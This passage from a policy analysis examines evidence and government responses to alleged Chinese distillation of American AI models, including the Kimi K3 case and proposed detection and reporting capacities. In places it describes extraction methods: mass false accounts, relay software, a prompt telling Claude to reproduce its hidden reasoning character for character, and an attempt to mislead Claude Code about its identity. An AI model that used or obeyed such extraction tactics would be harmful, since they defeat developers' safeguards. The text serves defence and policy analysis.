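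To separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing accounts, a researcher would need to compare a developer that lost its overseas chips but had never distilled with one that lost its accounts but kept its chips. Few firms are large enough to compare, and several of them rented chips abroad and also, according to Anthropic, distilled Claude. The developers' own training records might show whether a run stopped for lack of chips or lack of data, but a government is unlikely to see those records unless an insider provides them.

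## Intelligence, public documents and the standard of proof

An AI company that discovers a copying campaign can see the accounts, payment cards and prompts involved, but usually not who employs the person behind an account, which firms a reseller supplies, or what the buyer did with the answers. Governments can sometimes learn these things from intercepted messages, bank records, insiders and the papers a suspect firm publishes about its own work. But they often can't reveal how they know, and how much proof they need depends on what action they want to take against the copier.

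### Who is behind an account

Suppose an AI company bans 500 accounts that all connected through one rented server in Singapore. The company's own records can't show who was behind them, but a government can investigate further. It can order a bank under its jurisdiction to name the holder of a card used to pay for the accounts. It can ask Singapore's police, through a mutual legal assistance request, for the hosting company's contract and the customer list of the business reselling access. An intelligence service may already be reading the messages of the reseller or its customer. With luck, the government can trace the accounts to the reseller, and then to the firm that bought the access.

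CNAS wants the NSA to give American AI companies this kind of information, including who is behind anonymous credentials and how transfer stations are connected. In its April memorandum, the White House promised to tell companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

Attributing the copying to a state is harder than attributing it to a firm, because a government can be involved to different degrees. It might order the copying, encourage it, know about it and do nothing, or only be able to find out about it. CNAS cites a congressional finding that two large transfer stations, CloseAI and BianXie AI, send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law obliges both carriers to cooperate with the security services, which could therefore probably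 have learned of the traffic. This isn't evidence that they did, or that any official asked for the copying.

### What investigators found in the open

Reuters reporters found the Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper on OpenAI's o1 by reading more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Their article, which The Straits Times carried in November 2026, also describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. The researchers refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, then used the plans to help train a smaller model. Other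 records described specialist workers who prepare the training material and software that automates distillation.

These papers fill a gap in usage records, because the developers admit under their own names that they trained models on the answers. A court could read the admission without learning any secrets. But researchers publish what they consider acceptable, so a review of published papers will mostly find open and fairly small projects, and a firm that runs thousands of false accounts is unlikely to describe them in a patent.

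Reuters also found that the government documents did not instruct companies to distil American models, although they did encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports the technique for industrial uses.

CNAS looked for servers instead of documents, using Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and records what software responds. It searched for two transfer-station programs, One-API and New-API, whose documentation describes them as "key redistribution" systems. CNAS compared their locations with those of similar open-source tools, because Hong Kong and Singapore have many data centres and would show high numbers for almost any server software. It gives no counts, so readers can't judge how large the excess in those two places was. Such a scan can also miss operators who conceal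 their servers. For example, the service that Microsoft sued over stolen credentials sent its traffic through tunnels run by the network company Cloudflare.

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published by the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2026, covers the software and shops that provide access to American AI models, as well as chip smuggling and chipmaking equipment. According to ASIS International, the committee examined public code for relaying requests to these models, and GitHub users had copied and modified two of these code projects about 11,000 times. On the shopping site Taobao, top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions but only 7,000 repeat purchases. This pattern looks more like many individual customers than a few laboratories, although a laboratory could also buy through many accounts.

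The committee named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading universities as customers of services built on such software. CNAS more carefully describes the three companies as clients that CloseAI claims to have. A reseller's advertising is weak evidence of who its customers are, because claiming famous ones helps it sell. The committee called the conduct "systematic, state-adjacent, and strategically directed". The software and the sales figures support "systematic", but they don't show who, if anyone, directed the conduct.

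Congress can also ask AI companies for information, and their answers have become more specific. In April 2025 the committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models, and leading American companies told it they had "high confidence" of this, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Just Security reports that by 2026 OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Two House committees have since begun to question American companies about the Chinese models they use. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) says the first letters went to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

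### The September advisory

In a September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how the firms develop models. The scale is evidence of the firms' effort, but it doesn't measure how much they gained. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too.

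The agencies say the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they use "likely" as American intelligence reports normally do, they mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Awareness is a modest claim, and the government is almost certainly aware by now, because American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. But the agencies have published nothing to show what Chinese officials knew in late 2024, when the campaigns allegedly began. CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", which is a stronger claim than the agencies made, since they were describing the strategy of companies.

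The agencies list dates, models and targeted skills for several of the firms. They say, for instance, that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. They don't explain how they know this, and they have published no logs, messages or internal documents.

The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which hints at a source. OpenAI has published this model's weights, so anyone can run it on their own machines, leaving OpenAI with no record of its use. The agencies therefore probably learned of this from Moonshot's side, through a document, a program or a person, or from a company that hosted the model for Moonshot. The model is also a strange entry on a list of malicious distillation, because nobody needs a false account to use an open model.

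### Dates that don't fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve American models existed.

| Models on the agencies' list | Released | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
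| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI models. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

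Later versions of DeepSeek's models could explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 throughout 2025, ending with V3.2 in December. If "V3" means the whole series, every model on the list came out in time for at least one version. But "mid-2025" must then be wrong, because Sonnet 4.5 only came out on 29 September. R1 is harder to explain, because its May update came out six days after Sonnet 4 and before Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

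Alternatively, the agencies may have obtained a list of models that DeepSeek's software could call, and mistaken it for a list of models that DeepSeek had used to train R1 and V3. That might also explain the odd names. Or someone may have written "mid-2025" instead of "late 2025" by mistake. As far as is publicly known, the agencies haven't explained the dates.

The dates also weaken what the agencies say about cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on the original V3. Of the models on the list, only the older OpenAI ones could have contributed to that version.

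None of this seriously weakens the basic accusation against DeepSeek, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported campaigns by the firm, based on their own records. But readers have to trust the agencies on nearly everything else in the advisory, and an apparent mistake in one of the few parts they can check is a reason for some caution.

### The Kimi K3 case

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its new Kimi K3. He said the firm had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could quickly switch between methods of access to avoid detection. As Johnson pointed out, he did not say how the government knew. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. In September the agencies repeated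 the accusation in their advisory.

The timing limits what Moonshot could have done. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, on 9 June. Moonshot had released K3 by 22 July, 43 days later. For at least 18 of those days, Fable was switched off for everyone because of the Commerce Department's letter. Unless Moonshot had access before the release, it had at most about 25 days to collect Fable's answers, train on them and publish the result.

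K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and pre-training a model of that size takes months, so Moonshot must have done most of it before Fable came out. Post-training can be much faster. About 1,000 answers were enough to improve some of the small student models that Rawat and colleagues trained, and a firm with hundreds of accounts could collect that many in an hour. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable to refine K3, but not to build most of it.

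Moonshot had another reason to query Fable. When Moonshot released K3, it said the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models it had tested. It may have taken Fable's scores from published sources, but if it ran the tests itself, it would have sent Fable many difficult questions. Testing alone isn't distillation, though Anthropic's terms would still have forbidden it.

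Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from architectural changes and not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A firm can, however, redesign its model and also train it on a rival's answers. In September, China publicly rejected the American distillation claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used the claims to "contain" Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Neither reply, as reported, addresses the alleged internal platform.

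| Kind of evidence | What is public | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot for May to July | Large-scale use of Claude, partly for Moonshot's own customers |
| Usage records | OpenAI links part of an attempt to extract protected reasoning to people associated with Moonshot | An attempt to copy another company's model |
| Computing power | Kratsios says Moonshot used Nvidia GB300 servers, possibly in Thailand | The means to train K3, but not the data used |
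| Intelligence | The White House and the agencies say Moonshot used Fable to develop K3 | The whole accusation, if the undisclosed source is reliable |
| Insiders | A source tells Reuters that Moonshot now distils Google's and Meta's models more | Distillation in general |
| Tests on K3 | No published result | Nothing yet |

In cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, an insider says Moonshot turned to Google and Meta because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to reach. This implies that Moonshot had been distilling at least one of them before, but the insider is anonymous and wasn't talking about K3 in particular.

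Outside analysts have mostly discussed distillation in general. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on computing power strongly affect the pre-training of flagship models. His account fits the timing of Fable and K3, but it isn't evidence about what Moonshot did.

Moonshot describes K3 as an open model, so outsiders should be able to use Rawat and colleagues' method to compare it with an earlier Kimi model, and Anthropic could test K3 on questions from its own log. A positive result would be useful independent evidence, but a negative one would mean little because the method needs a model's full reasoning, and Anthropic now has its models summarise theirs.

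The White House and the agencies may have relied on the same source, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that Moonshot distilled Fable, then receives a report that is ten times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 91 per cent. A second report of the same quality from an independent source raises it to 99 per cent, but one that repeats the first source leaves it at 91 per cent. The public can't tell whether the September advisory drew on an independent source or repeated an earlier one. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude, but it remains uncertain whether Fable contributed much to K3.

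### How much proof each response needs

| Response | Who decides | What they must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | The agencies that issue it | No legal minimum |
| Entity List entry | A committee of several government departments | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the firm acts against US security or foreign policy interests |
| Sanctions under the 2022 intellectual property act | The President | A knowing part in, or benefit from, significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the United States |
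| Civil suit | A judge or jury | That the claim is more likely true than not |
| Criminal conviction | Usually a jury | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

A warning can rest on almost anything, including intelligence that the agencies never publish. Customers and investors may still avoid a firm that the FBI has named, and the firm has no trial in which to clear itself.

To add a firm to the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the firm is involved in activities against American interests, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The Supreme Court used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe what a police officer needs to stop someone in the street, which is less than an arrest requires. Anthropic's match between account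 metadata and named Moonshot staff would probably meet this standard. A fingerprint test with an uncertain error rate could be one of several facts supporting a listing. Officials must have these facts, but they don't have to publish them.

Being on the list restricts what a firm can buy, including advanced chips. It may not stop the distillation, because an American company might still be free to answer the firm's requests over the internet.

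The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 has harsher consequences and more conditions. The President must identify foreign persons who knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security or economic stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. The President must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. The act also covers those who gave significant support to such a theft, which IAPS thinks could include resellers. The government first used the act on 24 February 2026.

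Stolen weights would easily satisfy the trade-secret condition, but IAPS admits that applying it to distillation would be a novel interpretation. The government's best argument for distillation would probably involve hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware quotes a prompt from Anthropic's September report that told Claude to output its earlier reasoning "verbatim, exactly character for character". OpenAI's accusation also concerns protected reasoning, but it refers to "people associated with" Moonshot, so the government would still have to connect them to the firm. Intelligence could be particularly useful for proving that the firm acted "knowingly", since an internal message about avoiding a ban would show that the firm knew it had no right to access.

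In a civil suit for breach of contract, Anthropic would have to show that its claim was more likely true than not. It might well be able to prove from its logs that Moonshot's staff used Claude through false accounts. But it would have to disclose evidence to Moonshot, including some of its methods for detecting distillation. Moonshot would in turn have to disclose its training records, which could settle whether K3 learned from Fable. Moonshot might refuse, or ignore the case. The court could then rule for Anthropic by default, but Anthropic would struggle to collect any money in China.

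A criminal conviction requires the most proof and usually a defendant whom the police can arrest. Linwei Ding worked for Google in the United States, and prosecutors could show which files he had taken. An engineer in Beijing who used Claude through a transfer station would be far harder to convict. Prosecutors would have to show that the engineer was behind the account and knew that the access was fraudulent. The station would have mixed the engineer's requests with those of thousands of strangers. Prosecutors could still bring charges, because an indictment requires only probable cause, and the government could then publish detailed allegations without having to prove them at trial.

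### Evidence that nobody can show

When an intelligence service publishes an intercepted message, the target learns which channel to stop using. A source inside a Chinese laboratory could go to prison if exposed. Such evidence is therefore much easier to use for a warning or an Entity List entry than for a prosecution. When someone challenges sanctions that rest on emergency economic powers, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone. In a criminal trial, the government can ask the judge for permission to replace a classified document with a summary. If the summary would make the trial unfair, prosecutors may have to choose between revealing the secret and losing the charge.

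Investigators can sometimes avoid this choice by using secret information only as a lead. If the NSA learns from an intercept that a reseller supplies Moonshot, the FBI can request the reseller's payment records through the ordinary legal route. A court would see those records but not the intercept. This works only if the local authorities cooperate and the reseller has kept its records. Defence lawyers may still ask how the FBI knew where to look.

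Firms can challenge some government lists in court. Alibaba contested its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked certain restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The Entity List is harder to challenge because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review.

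### No listing for distillation so far

By early December 2026, the US government had not publicly sanctioned any firm for distillation or put one on the Entity List for it. The nearest case is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which Commerce listed on 23 November together with Megaspeed and five other companies. The stated reason, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, was a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The state-run Global Times complained that the rule described no specific violation by Apex, which is possible because officials can list a firm for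 what it might do.

It is easier to justify listing a firm over chips than over distillation. Chips have serial numbers, invoices and shipping papers, and export controls clearly apply to them. A listing for distillation would lead to arguments about what the firm took and whether taking it was unlawful.

Politics can also matter more than proof. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the Trump administration had still not listed the firm in June 2026 because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, attributes the proposed listing to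 that contribution, so the case doesn't seem to have been about distillation.

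## What governments could build

Nearly all the public evidence of copying has come from companies that searched their own logs, or from agencies that did not explain how they knew. Governments could build six capacities that would produce more evidence and make it easier to check. These capacities differ greatly in cost and in how soon they would work, and several would be of little use until another is built.

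| Capacity | Evidence it yields | Natural operator | What it needs most | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of warning signals | Links between accounts at different companies | An industry forum | Legal assurance on antitrust and privacy | A limited exchange among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Intelligence support | Who is behind an account or a reseller | An intelligence agency | Cleared staff at the companies | Small programmes, and a presidential order for more |
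| Testing laboratory | Independent provenance tests | A public testing body | Fingerprints from model owners | None known |
| Duty to report weight theft | Early notice of a theft | A national cyber or AI agency | A law, and monitoring that notices thefts | Partial duties in some places |
| Secure computing facilities | Reliable records of what left the building | Developers, with state help | Money, special chips and years of work | Plans and draft standards |
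| Standing assessment | A public finding on each suspected copier | A government department | Evidence from the other five | Two bills before Congress |

### Pooling warning signals

When a company bans a group of accounts, it usually knows their payment cards, their internet addresses and the fixed instruction in their prompts. A rival with those details could find the same operator among its own customers within minutes. But some of the account holders may be innocent, and sharing their details in plain form would expose them. CNAS suggests borrowing a method from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members exchange hashes of terrorist content instead of the content itself.

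Suppose Anthropic bans 300 accounts, each with its own payment card, and puts a hash of each card number in a shared database. OpenAI computes the same hashes for its own customers and finds 290 matches. Some matches could be innocent, because many people pay for more than one AI service. But if three in ten of Anthropic's ordinary customers also paid OpenAI, that overlap would produce only about 90 matches. An innocent explanation for 290 is very hard to find, and OpenAI can now look closely at accounts that had seemed unremarkable.

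Hashing works less well for prompts, because the distillers vary their wording and any change produces a different code. Members could hash only the parts that stay the same, or use a looser hash that gives similar texts similar codes, though this would produce more false matches.

Hashes don't protect short pieces of data very well either. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds. Anyone with a copy of the database could therefore recover the addresses, and payment card numbers are not much safer. To prevent this, the forum could mix a secret key into every hash and keep the key on a server that limits how many queries each member can send.

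The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious operator, since its members already exchange some of this information. CNAS points out that xAI was not a member in June 2026, and also wants the forum to admit routing services. Those services depend on access to American models, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in which government and industry would exchange intelligence on all kinds of threats to AI. CNAS wants both, with the industry forum handling the fast, high-volume exchanges. According to The Straits Times, the draft of H.R. 8283 and the House China committee's report both favoured a centre that the government helps to run.

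Antitrust law is one reason the companies share so little information. Competitors who agree which customers to refuse can look like a cartel, even if the customers are frauds. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably survive a legal challenge, but each company's lawyers have to examine each case, and they tend to be cautious. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed the same worry about cyberattacks in 2014 by announcing that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is technical and doesn't reveal prices or similar commercial secrets. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, has asked the two agencies for an equivalent statement on distillation.

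Congress wrote the 2014 position into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Toner told the Senate that AI companies already rely on this act when they warn one another about distillation. CNAS doubts that the act covers distillation, because a distiller misuses a commercial service and needs no malware or break-in. The act will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and the defence bill that the House passed in July would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

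The Stored Communications Act also limits the disclosure of customer data. Providers may disclose data to protect their own "rights or property", but CNAS considers it unclear how this exception applies to industry-wide sharing. The act is stricter about the content of messages than about records such as addresses, and stricter about disclosure to governments than to companies. An exchange among companies that leaves out prompts is therefore less legally risky than a government centre that collects them. CNAS counts hashed prompts as non-content, but a court might disagree because the looser hashes reveal something about the text.

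The exchange could also spread mistakes. Suppose five companies each wrongly flag one innocent customer in a thousand, and each automatically bans anyone whom another has flagged. An innocent customer who uses all five then has about a one in 200 chance of being banned by all of them. A company that receives a shared signal should therefore examine its own records before deciding whether to ban the customer, and customers need a way to appeal. Otherwise the largest AI companies would in effect run a joint blacklist, which might include a start-up or a university laboratory whose work competes with theirs.

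CNAS also suggests that the forum hire friendly attackers to test its members' platforms. If the attackers ran a mock distillation campaign across several companies, the forum could measure how much detection improves when the companies pool their signals. No company has published such a measurement.

### Intelligence for the companies

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises four promises the White House made in NSTM-4, its memorandum of April 2026. The government would tell AI companies about foreign distillers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The promise to share intelligence is the most valuable, because no company can lawfully intercept a reseller's messages.

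In June the president gave the agencies a more specific task. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, to help protect leading AI technology from threats that include distillation. The help may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, assistance with vetting staff, and security research that companies can't do alone. These forms of help are optional, and the order depends on Congress for money.

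CNAS recommends the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center as a template. The centre supports defence contractors, mostly by sharing unclassified information, which suits AI companies because few have secure rooms or staff with security clearances. For example, if the NSA learned from an intercept that a reseller operated from a particular block of internet addresses, it could pass the addresses to an AI company without saying how it found them. The company would then search its logs for accounts that had used those addresses.

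Some intelligence would reveal its source however carefully the agency worded it. CNAS wants the government to sponsor security clearances for a few people at each major company so that they could receive it. Toner notes that small voluntary programmes already exist at the NSA's AI Security Center and CAISI, and warns that slow processing of clearances could keep company staff from seeing what they need. She wants the intelligence services to name account holders and also to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation, whether their government helps, and whether internal emails or memos set out plans for it.

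A company that receives a tip can't question the source, so it should close an account only if its own records support the tip. The agency should also state whether its information originally came from a company, so that OpenAI, for example, doesn't mistake Anthropic's report for independent confirmation.

Privacy advocates will worry about companies passing information to intelligence agencies. People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and an agency with routine access to those questions would have a powerful surveillance tool. Detecting resellers doesn't require such access. The company can search its own logs and tell the agency how many accounts matched and which servers they used. If the agency wants anything more about a customer, it can go to a judge. CNAS wants any programme to stay within existing oversight rules, though it doesn't suggest new limits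 on what companies may hand over.

### A laboratory for suspect models

No government body is known to test whether one model was copied from another. Existing testing bodies look for dangerous abilities and weak security. For example, IAPS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, and would need few new skills to run provenance tests, but CNAS proposes only that CAISI write best practices.

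Such a laboratory could do what neither the accuser nor the accused can do convincingly, which is to run the test without an interest in the result. A blind trial might work like this:

1. The source model's owner registers a fingerprint when it releases the model, before any dispute.
2. When someone alleges copying, a technician collects the suspect model's answers through an ordinary account, or downloads its weights if they are public.
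3. The technician mixes the suspect with known descendants of the source and with models that certainly have no connection to it, and gives each a code number.
4. An analyst who doesn't know the code scores them all against a threshold set in advance.
5. The laboratory publishes the scores, including any mistakes on the known models.

This design gives an error rate for the specific case without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. With 19 unrelated models in the comparison, an innocent suspect that resembled the source no more than they did would have a one in twenty chance of scoring higher than all of them. But this holds only if the 19 are independent of one another. With one model from each of seven separate families, the chance is one in eight. As with the existing tests, governments should use the result only to support a case opened on other evidence.

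A central store of fingerprints would be an attractive target. A copier who knew the test questions could train his model to answer them differently, and one break-in could spoil the tests for every model in the store. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping only a hash of each fingerprint while the owner keeps the questions. In a dispute, the owner hands over the questions, and the laboratory checks that they produce the registered hash. It then puts them to the owner's model to confirm the answers. The dated hash also stops an owner from waiting to see a competitor's model and then choosing questions that happen to match it. The questions should be used for only one dispute, since the accused will have to see them.

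The laboratory needs no new legal powers to test published models, and a small team could do that work. To test a closed model that the public can query, it needs accounts that the operator doesn't recognise as the government's. To test a secret model, it needs a court order or a spy. The laboratory also needs permission to run Chinese models. IAPS wants Congress to bar federal agencies from using models made by firms that the government has identified as distillers, with an exemption for national security and research. If Congress adopts the ban, the exemption will have to cover provenance tests.

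Foreign developers may not trust an American government laboratory to judge American complaints. Having a counterpart in another country repeat the test would help, as would letting the accused see the method and send an expert. The laboratory should also accept complaints from small developers, who need its protection more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Most of the fingerprint studies concern open models, and the victim of unlicensed derivation could easily be a university whose model a large company has renamed.

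A draft federal bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have NIST and the Energy Department set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies. The testbeds would examine models' capabilities and weaknesses, but they could also be used to test where a model came from.

### A duty to report stolen weights

A government can't investigate a theft that the victim doesn't report. Early notice would let intelligence services look for the stolen model and let other developers check for the same intruder. The owner could also make a fingerprint of the exact version that was taken.

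California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service that copies a model to sort through intercepted phone calls may never cause a traceable injury, in which case the developer would not have to report the theft.

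New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, theft of model weights counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, a much lower bar than requiring an injury. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

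The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to report theft. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and the code lists exfiltration of weights as an example. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Developers who don't sign must still report serious incidents under the AI Act, but the Act defines these incidents by the harm they cause, so a developer could argue that a theft with no visible consequences doesn't count.

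US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in 2026 with requirements for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws that are less strict. The House defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, but only for the Defense Department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

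A better reporting duty would drop the injury condition. The developer would have to report whenever it had good reason to believe that someone had copied all or a substantial part of a model's weights without permission. It could send a short notice within 72 hours and a full account a month later. The duty should cover partial copies because a thief slowly copying out a file may have taken only a tenth of it when the company notices. The report would go to the government in confidence, in line with Toner's view that direct disclosure suits information that bears on national security. Companies might object that the report could leak, but Toner points out that spies can already reach sensitive information inside the companies, and the thief already knows about the theft.

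If companies must report only the thefts they discover, they have an incentive not to look. A careless developer would report no incidents and seem safer than one whose good monitoring had found several. A reporting law therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring, and someone to check it. Under the draft bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes, the Government Accountability Office would audit the measures that protect model weights. Employees could also reveal a theft that their managers wanted to hide. Toner urges Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act because existing law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. It may not protect these employees, since staying silent about a theft is often legal.

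### Data centres with the meters built in

A report of a theft is only as reliable as the records it is based on. A hardware meter on the outgoing network link and logs that an intruder can't alter would provide those records, but an ordinary data centre may have neither.

Governments have begun to plan more secure buildings, but mainly for themselves. In NSPM-11, the president asked for a roadmap within 90 days, to include high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for national security uses. These would serve the armed forces and the intelligence services. Private developers would benefit only if the government rented them space, or if the work produced chips and designs that anyone could buy.

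Renting space in a shared building would particularly help smaller developers. CNAS names World Labs and Chai Discovery as specialised companies that may be targets without adequate defences, and neither could easily build a facility to RAND's highest security level. Sharing would also address the complaint that expensive security standards favour the largest firms. But several companies' weights would then be in the same building, so each company would need its own isolated network, and the landlord should not hold any of the keys.

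Staffing would also be contentious. Toner thinks serious protection against insiders requires intensive vetting and monitoring, which state employment law may discourage, and she wants Congress to consider removing that obstacle. She also insists that the vetting target specific individuals and not become a measure against immigrants.

The testing laboratory would eventually need a protected machine that can compare two models and release only the score. Suppose police seize a server that they think holds a stolen copy of a closed model. The most reliable test compares the seized model's weights directly with the owner's, but the owner won't send its weights to a government office, and the police can't hand over their evidence. Both could load their files into the protected machine instead.

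Even a perfectly secure building can't prevent adversarial distillation, which uses the answers a model gives to paying customers. It is also by far the slowest of the six capacities to build. A government that spent all its money on secure buildings would protect the weights but learn nothing about who was querying the model.

### A standing assessment

Each accusation so far has come in a different form, as a company blog post, a post on X or a joint advisory, and nobody has had to use the same definitions or follow up a year later. H.R. 8283 would require the government to determine within 180 days which foreign entities had carried out model extraction attacks and which ran networks of fraudulent accounts. It would also have to record where and how they operate, whether their governments gave them material help, and how well different detection methods work. The government would report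 to Congress 30 days later, update the report yearly for three years, and publish a list of attackers.

According to Just Security, the main benefit would be detailed findings on each case. The public record doesn't show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation, and officials who knew could match their response to the conduct. A published finding would also be harder for Beijing to dismiss than claims from the accused laboratory's competitors, but only if it contained evidence beyond those companies' own figures.

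The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, with the Commerce Department in charge of the assessments. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million up to 2031, provided Congress appropriates the money. That is about $7 million a year, enough for about 28 people at an assumed $250,000 each. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but it is not among the proposals that Lau and colleagues list as circulating for that purpose in November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

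The AI Cyber Defense Act would supply the common standards. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop. NIST would then write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing such attacks. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 22 October. It has gone to the House Science Committee and faces the same deadline in January. Whitesides, at least, will be in the majority, and he co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

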